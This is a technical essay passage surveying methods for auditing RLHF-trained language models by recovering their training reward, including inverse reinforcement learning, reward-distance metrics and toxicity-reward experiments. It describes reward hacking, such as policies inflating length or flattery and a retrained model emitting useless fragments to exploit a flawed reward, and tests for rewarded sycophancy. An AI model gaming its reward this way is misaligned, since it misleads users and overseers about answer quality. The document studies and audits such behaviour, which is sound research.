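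Recent work has made the estimation problem easier without removing these ambiguities. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) characterise the compatible rewards for both finite and continuous sets of situations, and use a least-squares rule to pick one. They also bound how much errors in the estimated policy affect the chosen reward. Two auditors who follow the rule would therefore converge on the same reward as their data grows. However, they describe this reward as a representative of the compatible set, and the developer may have used any other member.

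Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An auditor might list length, flattery and refusal, for example, then estimate their weights. They prove that the error in matching the agent's behaviour, measured as excess KL divergence, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observed responses. In earlier guarantees, it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. A hundred times as many responses would thus reduce the error about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but each error counts only as much as it affects the fit, so the auditor still can't determine a combination of weights that leaves behaviour unchanged. The guarantee also holds when the feature list is incomplete, but the estimate then approaches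 the best fit using those features, which may differ from the training reward.

### Comparing rewards that differ only by shaping

Researchers who test a recovery method against a known reward need to measure how close the two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other token by token would count the three rows of the table above as different, even though they describe the same policy. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a distance between rewards that avoids this. It first replaces each reward *R* with a standardised version:

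$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here γ is the discount rate, and the capital letters inside the average are situations and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. The correction subtracts the average reward for leaving *s* and adds the discounted average reward for leaving *s*′. If someone has shaped *R*, each shaping term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier. It is 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

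The formula requires rewards for random pairs of situations, but most such pairs cannot occur in text. For example, adding one token cannot turn a partial answer about eggs into a partial answer about tax. An auditor can apply the same idea to whole answers by subtracting each prompt's average reward and correlating what remains.

A recovered reward can be a small distance from the true reward and still rank the wrong answer first. In the earlier three-answer example with rewards of 1, 1.3 and −1, using a wrong reference model put the first answer ahead of the second. Yet with the three answers weighted equally, the correlation between the true and recovered rewards is 0.98 and the distance is only 0.09. The correlation is high mainly because both rewards score the third answer far below the other two. An auditor who cares about choices between good answers should compare those answers separately.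 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses STARC metrics, a related family of distances that also disregard shaping and scale.

### Wrong assumptions about how the behaviour arose

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into actions. The log-ratio formula assumes that the agent has fully optimised reward minus a KL penalty. If it has not, the inferred reward can be wrong even when the observations are perfect.

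*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person moving through a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person plans at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. An observer then infers the rewards from the person's path, assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an agent considers every option and picks better ones with exponentially higher probability. Such an agent would walk to the bottom only if the reward there was not much smaller than the one at the top. The observer therefore overestimates the bottom reward, because the person chose it without seeing the other one. In randomly generated environments and a driving simulation, observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality for every agent inferred rewards much less accurately than observers who modelled the agent's irrationality correctly.

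In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider people whose plans change as time passes. Suppose buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results later has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumes consistent planning might conclude that the person enjoys paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents like this, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them.

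Discounting could mislead an auditor of language models too. Suppose a developer trained with PPO and a discount of 0.99 per token, with a single score at the end of each answer. At the first token, a final score of 1 is discounted to 0.61 in a 50-token answer and 0.13 in a 200-token one. Where scores are positive, the policy would learn to favour short answers. An auditor who assumed no discounting would report a reward for brevity that the reward model never gave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that others may find it hard to establish afterwards.

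According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a behavioural model that assumes a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds. Maximum causal entropy, the model closest to the KL-penalised objective, falls in between. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

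Because the implicit reward depends on the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, a small error in the probability of a rare answer can cause a large error in its reward. If a policy should give some answer a probability of one in a million and training leaves it at one in ten thousand, hardly any user will notice, but the implicit reward for that answer will be too high by 4.6 times beta. The formula is therefore least reliable for answers that the policy rarely gives, including many that an auditor of harmful behaviour would want to study.

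### Reading a reward from a single model

All of this assumes that the auditor has a reference model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that doesn't need one. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, the *endogenous reward*, which anyone can compute if they have the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into token probabilities).

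They start from a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the value of each action that best explains a set of expert demonstrations. If the expert chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, this means finding the values that make the demonstrations most probable. Next-token training also makes its text as probable as possible, and it computes probabilities from logits in the same exponential way. The logits therefore solve the inverse problem, and Li and colleagues treat them as action values. Subtracting the value of the situation that follows leaves a reward for each token. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel:

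$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The coefficient α corresponds to beta. The endogenous reward of a response is thus its log-probability, and responses the model makes more probable score higher.

The method's rewards for single tokens also depend on the overall level of the logits at each position, which next-token training doesn't determine. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the endogenous reward of the token chosen there by 5 and lowers the previous token's by 5. This is potential shaping again, so the changes cancel in the total reward, except for a constant that depends only on the prompt.

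One can object that such a reward always exists. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives all tokens some probability is optimal for some reward. Applying the formula to a network with random weights would therefore produce a reward for which the network is optimal, even though its output is gibberish. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form β log π, so describing the fitted probabilities as a reward adds no information.

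The reply is that the reward becomes informative if the training text comes from writers who were already pursuing something worthwhile. Li and colleagues assume an expert whose writing is optimal, apart from some randomness, for an unknown true reward. They accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not be enough to recover that reward exactly. Instead, they prove that for any two responses to the same prompt, the preference probabilities under the true and endogenous rewards differ by at most α*H*ε/2, where *H* is the response length in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token.

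This bound is too loose to be useful for ordinary answers. With α = 1, a length of 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.1, it allows the probabilities to differ by up to 5, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, every token's log-probability, including those of very rare tokens, would have to be within 0.002 of the expert's. The rewards may agree much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

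The assumption about the writers matters more. It is plausible for a model fine-tuned on carefully checked answers, where a likely response resembles what a competent person would write, but much less so for one trained on general web text, whose writers had many different aims and often repeated each other's mistakes. If 60% of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a model that predicts those pages accurately will assign the wrong answer a higher endogenous reward.

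Li and colleagues report that their reward outperformed methods that ask a language model to judge answers, and that it could surpass reward models trained on human labels. This suggests that likelihood tracked quality on their test material. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the idea in *LC-ERD*, but argue that the endogenous reward measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. They sample several solutions, keep those that pass a final check, and use the agreement among them to correct the reward. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above that of standard endogenous-reward methods. This is indirect evidence that likelihood alone had missed something, but accuracy after training doesn't measure how close either reward was to a true one.

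The objection is correct that the formula alone provides no evidence of a goal. As the reply shows, such evidence could come from the quality of the training text, which someone has to check separately. An auditor of preference training has a further problem, because the final policy's endogenous reward combines the effects of every stage of training. Subtracting the reference model's endogenous reward from the policy's, with α set to beta, gives the implicit reward again, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The objection also applies to this difference, since any two models produce one. But if the developer optimised the KL-penalised objective from that reference model, the auditor has a reason to connect the difference with a training reward.

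### Questions an auditor can and cannot answer

An auditor with both models can test whether the policy's reward favours flattery more when a user shares their own essay than when they share a stranger's. For each prompt, the auditor writes a flattering reply and a blunt one that make the same points, and subtracts the blunt reply's implicit reward from the flattering reply's. Suppose the gap is 0.5 for the user's own essay and 0.1 for the stranger's. The constant for each prompt cancels within its gap, and shaping doesn't affect totals for whole replies, so every reward that fits the policy gives the same two gaps. If beta is unknown, the auditor still knows that the first gap is five times the second. Whether the labellers or the reward model favoured flattery to the same degree depends on how well training converged.

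The auditor cannot tell from the trained model whether training rewarded refusing to explain how to make a poison more than it rewarded giving an honest opinion of an essay. Suppose the refusal has an implicit reward of 2.1 and the honest opinion has 0.4. Adding 3 to the reward of every possible reply about the essay raises the honest opinion to 3.4 and leaves the policy unchanged. Both reward functions fit the model equally well, but they rank the two replies in opposite orders.

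## Experiments with a known reward: inverse reinforcement learning

An auditor who recovers a reward from a released model usually has nothing to check it against. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the reward themselves. They train a language model with that reward, estimate the reward from the text the model writes, and compare the estimate with the original.

Three studies by an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, follow this design with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In nearly all of their experiments, the known reward comes from a toxicity classifier, a network that scores how abusive a text is. Such classifiers need little compute, and people have already labelled large public collections of comments as toxic or harmless. But many different networks can separate abusive text from ordinary text, so a recovered reward can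 predict toxicity labels well without being close to the reward used in training.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Sun and van der Schaar distinguish inverse reinforcement learning from imitation learning. Both start from a record of an expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, copies that behaviour by training a new policy to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward model, which can also score behaviour that the expert never showed. In an audit, the "expert" is the trained language model, however good or bad its answers are. According to *IR$^3$* (2026), which recovers a reward by a contrastive method, researchers have mostly used inverse reinforcement learning to guide the training of language models and seldom to audit them after RLHF.

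In the max-margin version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour. The method looks for weights *w* under which the expert's average features, μ(π<sub>E</sub>), score higher than those of any other policy by a margin:

$$w^\top\mu(\pi_E)\;\ge\;w^\top\mu(\pi)+1\qquad\text{for every }\pi\neq\pi_E$$

The margin rules out the useless solution in which every weight is zero. The margin's size is arbitrary, because multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every gap by ten.

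Nobody can list every other policy, so the usual algorithm builds a list as it runs. It finds weights, generates behaviour that does well under them, adds this behaviour to the list and finds new weights. With a language model, each repetition could mean another training run. Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, avoided this by using only one other policy, the same model before RLHF. They needed only text from the two models, not token probabilities. An auditor could do the same, but only with access to both the pre-RLHF model and the released one.

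### Recovery from outputs before and after RLHF

Joselowitz and colleagues began with a toy task in which a small model completed 250 prompts with adjectives. The known reward was +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and −0.5 for one on a toxic list, plus random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. Before RLHF, 151 of 500 completions were toxic, 217 were non-toxic and the rest were on neither list. After RLHF, 499 were non-toxic and none were toxic.

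The reward recovered from these outputs found about 90% of the sentences it was supposed to find (recall 0.90), but about a quarter of the sentences it picked out were wrong (precision 0.75). An appendix gives a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.73. On an evenly split set, the first pair of figures amounts to 80% accuracy, even though a short word list could reproduce the known reward almost perfectly. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.40, so the known and recovered rewards put about 70% of sentence pairs in the same order. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because two toxic sentences differ in known reward only by noise. If the comparison used the noisy scores, even a perfect separation of toxic from non-toxic sentences would give a tau of only about 0.5.

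For the main experiment, they took 2,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They split each comment into a prompt and a continuation, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic continuations. The known reward was a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw. They expected such small models to overfit and write worse text, but accepted this because they only wanted to recover the reward from the resulting behaviour.

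The recovered reward was a language model with a linear layer that turns its hidden state into one number. Training depended on *x*, the score of the non-toxic output minus the score of the toxic one:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\max(-x,\,-2x)$$

Mistakes count twice as much as successes, so a 1-point gap between a pair's scores adds 2 to the loss if the order is wrong and subtracts 1 if it is right. Unlike the classic method, this loss has no margin beyond which widening a correct gap stops lowering the loss, so the size of the scores depends partly on how long training continues.

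In the 2025 version of the study, the recovered rewards classify comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. The 2024 version reported 80.40% and 78.20%, with the smaller model ahead, so these figures provide little evidence about the effect of model size. The error analysis in the appendix also fits poorly with the 2025 accuracies. The table below gives the rates from that analysis for test comments. The last column is the average of the other two rates, which equals the accuracy when half of the comments are toxic.

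| Model | RLHF run | Non-toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic comments classified correctly | Implied accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | Successful | 99.2% | 50% | 75% |
| 410M | Successful | 74.0% | 95.2% | 85% |
| 70M | Poor | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 410M | Poor | 97.6% | 18.4% | 58% |

In the two successful runs, the reward recovered from the 70M model misses half of the toxic comments, while the one recovered from the 410M model misclassifies a quarter of the harmless ones as toxic. Both models were trained with the same reward, so at least one of these tendencies must come from the model or the recovery procedure.

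The last two rows come from models whose RLHF had barely changed their toxicity. The rewards recovered from them classify almost every comment as harmless. This control shows that the method needs a real change in the model's outputs and can't produce a good toxicity detector from the network and loss alone.

### Whether the recovered reward matches the known one

The choice of pairs supplied part of the answer. In the toy task, Joselowitz and colleagues took non-toxic outputs from the trained model and toxic outputs from the earlier one. In the Pythia experiment, they again treated the two sides of each pair as non-toxic and toxic. Suppose a developer had trained a model to be brief, and its answers had also become a little less abusive because shorter answers left less room for abuse. Anyone who paired toxic outputs from before training with non-toxic outputs from after it would recover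 a reward against toxicity and miss the reward for brevity.

Running the same procedure on a model trained with a different reward would test for this problem. If it produced a toxicity detector from a model trained for brevity, the choice of pairs would explain the result. Joselowitz and colleagues report no such run, and their poor RLHF models used the same toxicity reward as the successful ones.

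A copy of the original classifier would share its mistakes. On the test comments, the reward recovered from the 410M model agreed with the original classifier 72% of the time. Only the recovered reward was right on another 14.6% of comments, and only the original was right on the remaining 13.4%. If the recovered reward was 85% accurate, the original was about 83% accurate, and two classifiers this accurate would agree on roughly 73% of comments even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement is therefore little evidence that the recovered reward captured anything specific to the original classifier. Its slightly higher accuracy makes it a better toxicity detector than the original, but is also evidence against its being a copy.

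The 2024 version reports low and unstable correlations between the recovered and known rewards' scores for the 70M model, even as accuracy rose. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that correlation isn't enough to judge a recovered reward, which would be reasonable if the aim were to build a toxicity detector. For an audit, however, correlation with the known reward is a more direct test of the recovered reward than accuracy on human labels, and a low value is a bad sign.

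Their tests with edited comments show how the recovered rewards can diverge from the original. Paraphrasing a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article should hardly have changed its score, and the original reward moved only from 5.21 to 5.28. But the recovered rewards fell by more than half, from 14.29 to 6.62 for the 70M model and from 18.28 to 7.75 for the 410M model. When they removed an insult from the end of another comment, the original reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The 410M model's recovered reward also rose, from −8.74 to −2.27, but the 70M model's barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

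Accuracy also varied greatly between runs with identical settings, from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this to many rewards fitting the same behaviour. Unstable training with an unbounded loss could also cause it. An accuracy of 30% on a two-way choice means that the reward has the order mostly backwards. The researchers found their best rewards only after many attempts, with no consistent pattern in which attempts succeeded. They used toxicity labels to identify the best run, but an auditor who didn't already suspect that training concerned toxicity couldn't do this.

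### Distance from the known reward

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, directly measured the distance between recovered and known rewards. For each of four small models, they sampled 20,000 pairs of completions before and after training against a toxicity classifier. They computed the recovered reward from text features produced by a separate, publicly available encoder. They compared standard methods with one that gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They identified failures from either the estimate's score gaps or true toxicity labels.

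Their distance is a version of STARC. It subtracts each reward's average, rescales the rewards to the same size and adds up the remaining differences. The main text's formula gives 0 when two rewards differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, and 2 when they are exact opposites. Two unrelated rewards with bell-shaped scores are about 1.4 apart. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M with a maximum-entropy loss, which has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the chance that the reward scores a randomly chosen good example higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

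| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the known reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from the estimate's own gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failures found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The best classifier is further from the known reward than the standard method's estimate. Similarly, with the max-margin loss, using the estimate's own gaps raises F1 from 0.747 to 0.770 but increases the distance to the known reward from 0.686 to 0.850. Patel and colleagues write that the standard method, which needs no labels, came closest to the known reward, but in their results the closest estimate used true labels, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

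They also give a proof that focusing on failures makes the reward less ambiguous. Each pair restricts the set of acceptable weights, and requiring a larger gap on difficult pairs makes that set smaller. The mathematics is correct, but a smaller set need not be closer to the truth. For a linear reward, doubling every weight doubles every gap. Requiring larger gaps can therefore exclude rewards because their scores are small, without ruling out any ranking of the answers. They then claim that the distance from the true reward cannot increase, which the results in the table disprove.

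### A distribution over possible rewards

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a single estimate may look more certain than it is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) instead estimated how plausible each reward is. They used Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SmolLM models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training reward was again a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the earlier model. They treated the trained model's continuation as preferred, so the pairs did not depend on toxicity labels.

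Their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, θ<sup>⊤</sup>φ(*o*). The features φ(*o*) are averages of the language model's internal states over the text *o*. The recovery has three parts:

- **A prior.** Before seeing any pairs, each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight.
- **A likelihood.** The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of preferring the trained model's output *o*<sup>+</sup> to the earlier model's output *o*<sup>−</sup>:

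$$P(o^+\text{ preferred to }o^-\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big)$$

- **A posterior.** Combining the prior with the pairs gives an updated distribution over the weights. It has no simple formula, so they approximated it with a normal distribution *q* that treats the weights as independent. They chose its means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(\text{pairs}\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

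The first term favours weights that explain the pairs, and the second keeps the distribution close to the prior. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

With toxicity as the known reward, the recovered reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. As a detector of toxicity in single texts, it had an AUC of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger, which is good evidence that it contains information about toxicity. The share of correctly ordered pairs, however, measures how well the reward distinguishes the trained model's text from the earlier model's. On a set of high-risk prompts, only about 12% to 26% of the earlier models' continuations were toxic. If the pairs were similar, neither text was toxic in most of them, and a reward that detected only outright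 toxicity would have ordered about 63% correctly at best. The recovered reward must then reflect finer differences in toxicity, or other changes that came with training. Measuring the known reward's accuracy on the same pairs would help to show which.

Bou and colleagues also describe the recovered probabilities as well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a pair is in the wrong order, the predicted probability of the true outcome is at most 50%, so the squared difference is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the score should be at least 0.062, but they report 0.053. Presumably they calculated it after Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to outcomes. If so, the score describes the corrected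 probabilities more than the recovered reward.

### What the narrowing posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance. Their approximation treats the weights as independent, so this is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances. A lower value means a smaller region of plausible weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. They take this as evidence that the procedure makes the reward more identifiable.

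If the features are the model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the fall of 701 averages only 0.34 per weight, which makes the typical standard deviation about 16% smaller. Pairwise accuracy didn't improve, going from 0.760 to 0.752, although the AUC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

A posterior over linear rewards also narrows with more data whether or not the true reward is linear. If the model gives the observed preference a probability of *p*, each pair adds roughly

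$$\alpha^2\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)$$

to the inverse of the covariance. This quantity is never negative, so more pairs generally mean less variance. If someone assigned the preferences at random, the predictions would stay near 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, and the posterior would tend to narrow even faster than with informative preferences. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would warn the auditor about conflicting data or a badly specified reward. In a model like this, that warning would rarely appear.

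Dividing the data into rounds doesn't help by itself either, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in five batches or all at once. The difference between one round and five must come from additional pairs, the approximation, or the fivefold increase in optimisation steps.

The approximation can also hide the ambiguity it should measure. Suppose two features always have the same value, and each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1. If one weight were known, the pairs would reduce the other's standard deviation to 0.1. But neither is known, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction, so the correct standard deviation for each is still about 0.71. An approximation that treats the weights as independent gives 0.1 for both. Language-model features are often strongly correlated, so this error could easily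 matter in practice.

The helpfulness experiment, which used a different known reward, adds to the doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the final log-determinant was −1184 for helpfulness and −1285 for toxicity. Both posteriors cover the same number of weights, so they are almost equally narrow. Yet the AUC for single texts was 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.92 for toxicity. An auditor who saw only the width of the posterior would have been about equally confident in both rewards.

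### Uncertainty about unfamiliar text

The posterior also gives a variance for the reward of any text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and the text's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which accounts for the features' variances and correlations. They conclude that the method reliably flags text for which the inferred reward can't be trusted.

Most of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance. For a linear reward with independent weights it is

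$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\phi(o)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(o)=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2$$

The features are standardised, so a typical text has values near zero and an unusual one has large positive or negative values. If the weights have similar variances, the formula makes the variance of the reward roughly proportional to the squared distance from the average text. It would grow in much the same way if the preferences were random and the recovered reward meaningless.

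A large variance can still be a useful warning that a text is unusual. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting outputs. The variance detected them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average recovered reward and little better than chance for an ordinary toxicity score. But given the correlation of 0.989, measuring distance from the training data would probably work about as well, without recovering any reward. A low variance gives even less assurance. If the recovered reward favors politeness rather than accuracy, it will score ordinary polite errors highly and with low variance, because such texts are common in the training data.

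### Retraining with the recovered reward

All three studies also use the recovered reward to train the original model again. If the recovered reward captures what the known reward encouraged, the new model should behave like the one trained with the known reward.

The results in the 2024 version of *Insights from the Inverse* are mixed. Before RLHF, the 70M model's rate of toxic output was 12.38% on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that often lead to abusive text. The rate fell to 4.13% with the known reward and 3.49% with the recovered one. For the 410M model, the known reward barely changed the rate, from 23.65% to 23.49%, and the recovered reward raised it to 24.71%. Because the known reward had so little effect on the larger model, that model isn't much of a test of the recovered reward. Patel and colleagues retrained SmolLM2-360M and report final toxicity rates of about 4%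 with the known reward, 6% with their failure-based method and 9% with standard recovery.

Success here shows that the recovered reward discourages toxicity, but any competent toxicity classifier would do the same. A useful comparison would be to train another model with an unrelated toxicity classifier. If the model trained on the recovered reward resembled the original model more closely than the comparison model did, for example by avoiding the same harmless words, the recovered reward would have captured something specific to the original reward.

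Retraining is better at exposing faults, because PPO moves the policy towards whatever text the reward scores highly, including text unlike any of the pairs. Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with the average reward from their round-1 posterior, and the model learned to exploit it. When the prompt was a complaint about writers who profit from other people's pain, the model continued with fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not abusive but are useless as continuations. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the known reward.

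They attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior. But the retraining used only the average of the posterior, so the width had no direct effect. A simpler explanation is that the average improved as more pairs came in. They also say the round-1 reward came from single-round inference. If it is the same single-round estimate that ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly, it did slightly better than the five-round estimate at ordering pairs, yet the model trained on it produced nonsense. In that case, an auditor who checked only the pairs would have accepted it.

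### A different reward and the choice of prompts

Bou and colleagues' helpfulness experiment comes closer than the earlier work to testing whether the recovered reward depends on the training reward. They trained models with an existing helpfulness reward model, on prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and applied the same recovery procedure. The recovered reward ordered 72.5% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The method can therefore recover some signal from training unrelated to detoxification.

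The experiments compared each recovered reward only with the reward for its own task. Applying every recovered reward to both tasks could test whether each one matches its own task specifically. The reward recovered from a detoxified model should predict the toxicity classifier's scores better than the reward recovered from a helpfulness-trained model does, and should predict helpfulness scores worse. If the two recovered rewards predicted both sets of scores equally well, they might reflect general features of RLHF-trained text, such as fluency or a polite tone.

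The prompts also limit what the method can recover. Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which the earlier model's text was toxic and the trained model's was not, while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. The recovered rewards were furthest from the known one when such pairs were scarce, and their failure-based method then did no better than the standard methods and sometimes slightly worse. Their main experiments used only highly toxic prompts to ensure a strong signal. An auditor who asked the same two models about cooking would get harmless answers from both, and could collect thousands of pairs without learning that training had penalised abuse.

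## Experiments with a known reward: contrastive reconstruction and breakdown into features

The toxicity experiments used a narrow reward and mostly small models. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B with five reward models that score chat answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Their method recovers a reward from sampled answers, splits it into features that a person can inspect, and removes those that seem to reward the wrong thing.

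Their main target is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its most common form as feature-level exploitation, in which the policy produces more of some surface trait, such as length or flattery, that tends to accompany high scores but doesn't improve answers.

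### Picking out the trained model's answer

For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues sample one answer from the RLHF-trained policy and *K* answers from the reference model, with *K* normally set to 4. A separate network, the scorer, gives each answer a number *s*. They turn these numbers into probabilities and train the scorer to give a high probability to the answer that came from the policy:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ came from the policy})=\frac{\exp s(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp s(x,y_j)}$$

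Like the toxicity experiments, this needs only text from the two models.

We can work out the best possible scorer with Bayes' rule. If answer *i* came from the policy and the others came from the reference model, the probability of drawing this set of answers is

$$\pi(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)$$

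The product on the right covers every answer in the set, so it has the same value whichever answer came from the policy, and it cancels. Only the ratios matter, and the loss is lowest when

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

If RLHF reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, this equals *r*(*x*, *y*)/β plus another constant that depends only on the prompt. Beigi and colleagues include β when they relate the policy to the reward but drop it when they solve for the reward, so their formula is correct only if β is 1. With β restored, the scorer uses samples to estimate the implicit reward divided by β, while the implicit reward itself is computed from probabilities.

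Suppose RLHF made a short answer about boiling eggs four times as probable and a long one half as probable. The ideal scores are log 4, or 1.39, for the short answer and log 0.5, or −0.69, for the long one. If a set contains the short answer and four long ones that each score −0.69, the chance that the short answer is the one from the policy is 4/(4 + 4 × 0.5), or 67%.

When *K* is 1, this loss is the logistic loss that Bou and colleagues used when they treated the trained model's text as preferred. Their recovered rewards were therefore also estimates of a log ratio, restricted to weighted sums of fixed features.

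The samples contain little information about the size of large gaps. If the policy's answer leads four rivals by 5 points each, the loss is only 0.027, so doubling the lead barely lowers it. Log ratios for long answers can easily differ by more than 5. An auditor should trust the scorer's ranking of such answers more than the differences between their scores.

### Agreement with five known rewards

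Beigi and colleagues trained a policy against each of the five reward models, recovered a reward from the policy's answers, and compared its scores with those of the original model. Each figure below is an average over three runs. The Spearman correlation compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, and the last column shows the overlap between the top tenth of answers under the original reward and the top tenth under the recovered one.

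| Known reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap in the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but only UltraRM reaches that. These are still the closest matches to a known reward in any of the studies so far. In the toy task of Joselowitz and colleagues, the known and recovered rewards put about 70% of pairs in the same order. The high correlations also support using the log-ratio formula after RLHF, because they would probably be low if PPO had stopped far from the optimum.

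How strongly this result supports the formula depends on which answers they compared, which they don't specify. If the test set mixed answers from the trained policy and the reference model, a scorer could do well just by recognising which model wrote each answer. In their retraining experiment, the known reward averaged 4.55 for the trained policy and 2.15 for the reference model. If the rewards for each model's answers had a standard deviation of 1, knowing only which model wrote each answer would give a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the known reward. Comparing only answers from the same model would remove this shortcut.

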